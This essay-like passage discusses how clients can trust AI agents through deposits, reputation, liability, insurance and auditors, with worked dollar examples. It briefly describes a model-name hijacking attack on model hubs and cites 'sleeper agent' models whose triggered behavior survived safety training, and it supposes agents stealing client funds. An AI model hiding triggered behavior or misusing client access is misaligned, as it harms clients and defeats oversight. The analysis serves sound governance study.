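In *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how a stranger could take over a model's name after its owner deleted their account. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face identify a model by the account name followed by the model name. If a deleted account's name became available again, a stranger could register it and publish a different model under the old one's full name. Software that still fetched the model by name would then receive the stranger's version. Unit 42 showed that this affected model catalogs run by Google and Microsoft. In response, Google began scanning daily for models whose original account had disappeared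 and stopped customers from deploying them.

A site could prevent this by never giving a deleted name to anyone else. Users can protect themselves by requesting a particular version of a model, as Unit 42 recommended, because a new owner can't change what an old version contains.

### One record behind a hundred copies

Copying an agent can increase the amount at risk while the operator and the configuration stay the same. The copies' jobs can reasonably count toward one record of competence, at least until their memories diverge. The copies also share their faults, so a hundred of them can all make the same mistake on the same day. But the shared record is worth far too little to protect against theft. If 100 copies of the bookkeeping agent each have access to a different client's account, the operator can take 500,000 dollars at once and lose standing worth 4,000 dollars.

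If k copies can each take g dollars, the earlier condition for making theft unprofitable becomes

p(D + S) ≥ k × g

Here p is again the chance of discovery, D the deposit and S the standing. The left-hand side doesn't grow with the number of copies, so clients can limit the total amount that one record guarantees at any time to p(D + S). If there is no deposit and discovery is certain, the limit is 4,000 dollars, which covers four jobs with 1,000 dollars at risk each or 100 jobs with 40 dollars each. If discovery is half as likely, the limit falls by half.

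The alternative is to require a deposit for each concurrent job. Dividing the condition by p and k gives

deposit per job = g/p − S/k

| Concurrent jobs | If discovery is certain | If discovery has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| 10 | $4,600 | $9,600 |
| 100 | $4,960 | $9,960 |

With 100 jobs, the good name reduces each deposit by only 40 dollars, to 4,960 dollars. Locking up that amount for the month until the client reviews the books costs about 21 dollars at 5% annual interest, roughly what a new agent gives up per job.

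Clients could also make the name more valuable by measuring probation in months instead of jobs. If a newcomer has to accept 20 dollars less per job for as long as one copy takes to do 200 jobs, an operator with 100 busy copies would give up 400,000 dollars, instead of the 4,000 it would give up under a 200-job probation. This works only if the operator would have had enough business to keep all 100 copies busy.

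Either limit requires somebody to count the jobs, since no client can see how many others have hired the same agent. A registry could reserve part of the guarantee whenever a client grants access, release it after the review, and refuse new reservations once the total reaches the limit. The operator should also have to sign each reservation, so a rival can't use up the guarantee with fake clients. An operator could still exceed the limit by persuading a client to skip the registry, but that client would have no guarantee.

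## Who pays when a record or attestation proves false

Deposits, fees and guarantees deter misconduct only if someone minds losing them. A track record carries the agent's name, but the agent may not care what happens to that name. Partly for this reason, Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot discipline language model agents.

### The case against reputation for agents

They describe reputation as a loop. People observe someone's conduct, judge it, and reward or punish it. Their judgments form a record, which people use to decide who gets the next job. For this to work, the rated party has to persist, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, remember what happened, and be worse off when punished. Others must be able to observe its conduct and learn from its punishment. New identities must also be expensive.

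Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund put the condition about observation into a formula. If helping someone costs c and is worth b to the recipient, reputation can sustain cooperation only if

q > c/b

where q is the probability of knowing the recipient's record. If help costs 1 and is worth 5, people need to know the records of more than a fifth of those they meet.

Hu and colleagues think humans meet all eight conditions because each has one body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied. They identify four features of agents that break them:

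- An operator can replace any part of an agent's configuration while the name stays the same.
- Its character is adjustable and unstable. In one study they cite, therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.
- Its weights stay fixed after training, so experience changes only notes that the operator can delete. An agent told that it has been in jail may write a convincing apology, but the lesson disappears with the text.
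- Copies cost almost nothing, so deleting a misbehaving agent doesn't take it out of circulation.

They would replace reputation with "harnesses" that constrain agents in advance. One part ties an agent's identity to its configuration, so any change triggers a new evaluation and resets its reputation. Another checks the agent's actions against a declared specification in real time, and a third restricts or shuts down an agent that departs from it.

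This is good advice for the small firm. Approving every new payee itself is a simple harness, and it protects the bank account better than a record of 200 good jobs does. But the proposal still depends on records, since resetting a reputation after each change makes sense only if an unchanged agent has one worth keeping. Somebody also has to write the specification and vouch that the monitoring software is running, and the firm has to trust that attester.

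### Forecasts and penalties

A record can be useful even if its subject doesn't care about it, just as crash tests help people choose cars. Most of the argument about bodies and suffering concerns punishment, which isn't necessary for forecasting.

| Condition | Needed for a forecast? | Who must meet it for a penalty to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | Yes, for the configuration | The principal |
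| Consistent behavior | Yes | Nobody, if the penalty is large enough |
| Repeated dealings | Only enough past jobs to judge by | The principal, unless a deposit or court provides the penalty |
| Memory | Only the registry's or client's | The principal as well |
| Observable conduct | Yes | Clients or a court must be able to observe it |
| Sensitivity to punishment | No | The principal |
| Costly identity | Yes, if operators can hide failures under other names | The principal |
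| Learning from others' punishment | No | Other principals |

Hu and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They consider trust based on an agent's inner commitments impossible, but call reliance on statistical regularities only "degraded". The degradation can be severe. They cite "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a particular trigger appears, whose hidden behavior survived safety training. A long record gathered without the trigger is weak evidence of how such a model will behave when the trigger appears.

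Whether a penalty works depends mainly on who decides to misbehave. The bookkeeping agent's operator has a body, a memory and a use for 5,000 dollars, even if the agent does not. Hu and colleagues similarly explain that reputation works for corporations, which also lack bodies, because people bear the consequences: shareholders lose money, executives can face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. By that reasoning, reputation can work for an agent too, as long as people behind it lose something.

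They also overstate the damage from free names. One passage says Friedman and Resnick proved that cooperation "collapses" when names are free, but another correctly mentions their result that much of the cooperation survives when newcomers pay dues. Cooperation may still collapse in markets where agents are very short-lived or thefts are very profitable, but the theorem doesn't show that agent markets will have these features.

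### Do agents behave better when others keep a record?

Sometimes an agent misbehaves even though its operator is honest. It would then help if agents themselves responded to reputation, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system the researchers built for groups of 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Some agents started out public-spirited and others selfish. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and of its own standing, with a score from −1 to 1. It also decided whether to stay connected to that partner, and it could gossip. The researchers ran each of three games five times. The table gives the average rates of cooperation, participation or successful investment in the last five rounds.

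| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving program | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The weights stayed fixed throughout, so an agent doesn't need lasting learning to behave differently when others keep a record. But no agent could drop its name and return under another. Hu and colleagues point out that the experiment shows reputation works when its conditions hold, and they doubt that those conditions hold on open networks. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of seeking a good record from the effect of avoiding bad partners, and writing about one's own reputation may itself encourage cooperation.

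In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) isolated the first effect more cleanly by having five small open models play single rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In half of the trials, the prompt said that future opponents would see the model's choice, and in the other half it said that the choice was anonymous. Telling the models that future opponents would see their choice raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the three models trained to reason step by step, and by 3.9 points among the other two.

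These effects are modest, and no future opponent existed, so they measure the response to a sentence in the prompt. When the choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes cheated partners with a perfect score more often than partners with a slightly lower one, which suggests that a good reputation can make its owner look easy to exploit.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models in four games. Without any added arrangement, the models consistently chose the selfish option. The researchers then tried four arrangements: repeated play with the same partner, changing partners whose past conduct was visible, a mediator that could act for the players, and contracts with payments that depended on what each player did. Contracts and mediation worked best, while cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed.

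Contracts can work by making defection less profitable than cooperation. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and the victim nothing. If both players sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the victim 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Neither player has to care about its reputation or expect another round, but someone has to enforce the payment.

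### Making the principal pay

Courts already hold people and companies liable when a record or attestation proves false. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes AI under current law as property, which has no duties and can't be liable. A company can't escape liability simply by blaming its software. When a customer relied on wrong information from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and rejected it.

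Liability could replace much of the bookkeeping operator's deposit. When half of all thefts were discovered, the operator needed a 6,000-dollar deposit. If a court also makes every discovered thief repay the stolen 5,000 dollars, a 1,000-dollar deposit is enough. This assumes that the client can find the operator, that a lawsuit is worth the expense, and that the operator still has the money.

It is harder to decide who should pay when the operator is honest. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that the most difficult cases will arise when an AI system acts beyond its user's control or direction. If the law requires proof of carelessness, a careful operator pays nothing and the client bears the loss. Holding the operator liable regardless of fault protects the client, but makes the operator pay for conduct it may have had no practical way to prevent.

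Insurance can spread such losses. Suppose 1,000 operators each have a 1% chance per year of an honest mistake that costs a client 5,000 dollars. The expected annual loss is 50 dollars per operator, compared with 300 dollars in interest on a 6,000-dollar deposit. An insurer could also charge more for agents with poor records or weak restrictions, giving operators a reason to improve them. If premiums didn't depend on conduct, insurance would weaken the incentive to be careful.

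The 50-dollar premium would be far too low if many agents ran on the same model. A bad update that caused all 1,000 agents to make the mistake in one month would cost 5 million dollars, or a hundred years of premiums. Hu and colleagues note that insurers don't yet have the statistical methods to price agents. Without a history of claims, insurers can hardly know how often agents will fail together.

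### A company run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose that a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, hold the money. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. AI systems would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. A public registry would record its ownership and cryptographic keys.

An AI manager would hold the A-corp's main key and could issue limited permissions to other agents. Every action would carry a signature traceable to the A-corp. The A-corp couldn't escape responsibility by saying that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, because the law wouldn't recognize that agent as a separate party to blame.

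Arbel and colleagues call the link to a human owner "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which requires a stable entity with coherent goals that itself responds to penalties. They argue that an AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. An AI manager would therefore share control only with agents that it expected to pursue the same goals, and would avoid lawsuits that drained the A-corp's funds. A-corps that delegated badly would run out of money and disappear.

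This requires managers that plan competently over long periods and care about what the A-corp can do later. It doesn't require the AI to feel fear or shame, which answers part of the objection from Hu and colleagues. The experiments show that models respond to changed payoffs in short games, which is encouraging but much less than the theory requires. Meanwhile, clients bear the losses from the A-corps that fail.

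An owner would normally be liable only up to the value of their stake. If the bookkeeping operator puts 1,000 dollars into an A-corp that steals 5,000 and passes the money on to the operator, the operator could lose the whole stake and still gain 4,000. Arbel and colleagues rely on existing exceptions to limited liability. Courts can make owners pay personally if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud, and the corporate form doesn't protect an owner who orders a theft.

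But a client has to sue to use those exceptions, and an owner can empty the A-corp's account before anyone notices the theft. A deposit held by a third party is safer. Clients could also require the A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital, but they would need to know how many other clients relied on the same money.

Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require A-corps for agents that deal with the public, since a voluntary system doesn't help a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. Businesses would have to check an agent's credentials, much as banks check their customers, and could share liability if they failed to. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues instead for banning companies run by algorithms, which he expects to be useful mostly for crime. He also worries that they would register wherever regulation is weakest. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can require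 registration for access to their markets and to computing power.

### When nobody is left to pay

Hu and colleagues expect the link to a responsible human to weaken in stages. Most commercial services today have identifiable operators. As agents hire other agents, the person at the start of the chain may take the blame for decisions they hardly understood or controlled. Later, some agents may have no principal at all, because another agent created them or their owner abandoned them. Hu and colleagues point to agents on blockchains that already control their own wallets.

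A client can still be compensated when the chain is long. If the bookkeeping agent hires a payroll agent that steals, the small firm can hold the bookkeeping agent's operator responsible, and that operator can pursue the payroll agent's operator. This may be hard on the first operator, but it gives operators a reason to hire only agents whose owners can pay. The arrangement fails if the first operator is bankrupt or out of reach.

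*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying each agent's code to a responsible user and a blockchain identity. Its evidence so far comes from a prototype that measures the cost of verification and from simulated attacks on ratings. Such a link shows whom to blame, but it can't ensure that this person can pay.

A client can refuse to deal with an agent that has no owner, or demand a deposit large enough to cover the loss. The deposit compensates the client even if losing it would not deter the agent. Neither remedy helps if the agent harms someone who has no contract with it. Reid and colleagues point out that open networks have no central authority and that no existing actor is responsible for some of the risks. Providers would have to deny such agents computing power or payment services, which works only if most of them cooperate.

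### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All these arrangements depend on attesters to say who owns an agent, what it runs or whether it passed a test. An attester who signs a false statement also needs to lose more than a dishonest client would pay for the signature.

A reputation for honesty doesn't always provide this, because when the audited company chooses the auditor, a strict auditor may lose customers to a lenient one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

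Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements put the share at 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

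The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the bonuses. But it is strong evidence that the old auditors could measure pollution well enough and had little reason to report it, because many of the same firms became much more truthful when their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant's operators.

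### Removing a certificate authority

In website security, a *certificate authority* signs statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. The website chooses and pays the authority, as in Gujarat, but browser makers decide which authorities their software accepts, and an authority they reject has almost nothing left to sell.

In 2011 an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar created more than 500 false certificates, and someone used one to impersonate Google to users in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion weeks earlier but had not warned the public. Browser makers removed it from their lists of trusted authorities, and it went bankrupt in September, less than a month after the false Google certificate became public.

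The penalty also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for many of its websites and had to replace their certificates in a hurry. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands to give the government more time. Removing an authority does more damage when more websites depend on it, so a large authority has some reason to doubt that browser makers will remove it.

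The removal of Entrust in 2024 was more orderly. Google cited years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, rather than an attack. It announced in June that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after a date that autumn but would still accept older ones until they expired. Mozilla took a similar step. Customers had time to switch, and Entrust sold its public certificate business the following year.

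Registries of AI agents could copy this approach. Canceling every attestation from a bad attester at once would stop honest agents from working, which makes the threat to do so less believable. Refusing only new attestations is easier to carry out, but it leaves old false ones in use. That may be acceptable when an attester has been careless with paperwork, but it is hardly acceptable after a break-in like DigiNotar's.

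### What AI evaluators have to lose

AI evaluators in some ways resemble Gujarat's old auditors more than its reformed ones, because developers often choose who tests an unreleased model and what access the testers get. The EU AI Act even lets providers assess themselves for most listed high-risk uses. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that AI audits rarely lead to anyone being held accountable.

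Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, said it took no payment from OpenAI for evaluating GPT-5. But METR disclosed in its August 2025 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, because METR had received sensitive information. METR said its other published reports had not been subject to this requirement. An evaluator who needs early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even without payment.

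Government institutes don't depend on fees from developers, although they may still need their cooperation. Arena sells evaluations and also publicly ranks developers' models. None of this shows that any evaluator has biased its results, but the Gujarat auditors also looked respectable until someone repeated their measurements.

An AI evaluator that is wrong seems to suffer mainly embarrassment. No one can put it out of business by refusing its signature, as browser makers can do to a certificate authority. Errors are also harder to prove than in Gujarat, where a second reading from the same chimney could show whether the first was wrong. If an agent passes a test and steals a year later, the evaluator may have been careless, the operator may have changed the configuration, or the test may never have covered that situation.

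A registry could fix some of this for bookkeeping agents by collecting a standard fee from every operator, assigning evaluators at random, and having someone else repeat one test in five on the same configuration. A dishonest operator who expects to steal 5,000 dollars would pay an evaluator almost that much for a false pass. If the repeat test always exposed the lie, the evaluator would need at least 25,000 dollars at risk, in deposits or future business, to turn down the bribe. If forty clients relied on the same attestation, the operator could steal 200,000 dollars, and the evaluator would need 1 million dollars at risk.
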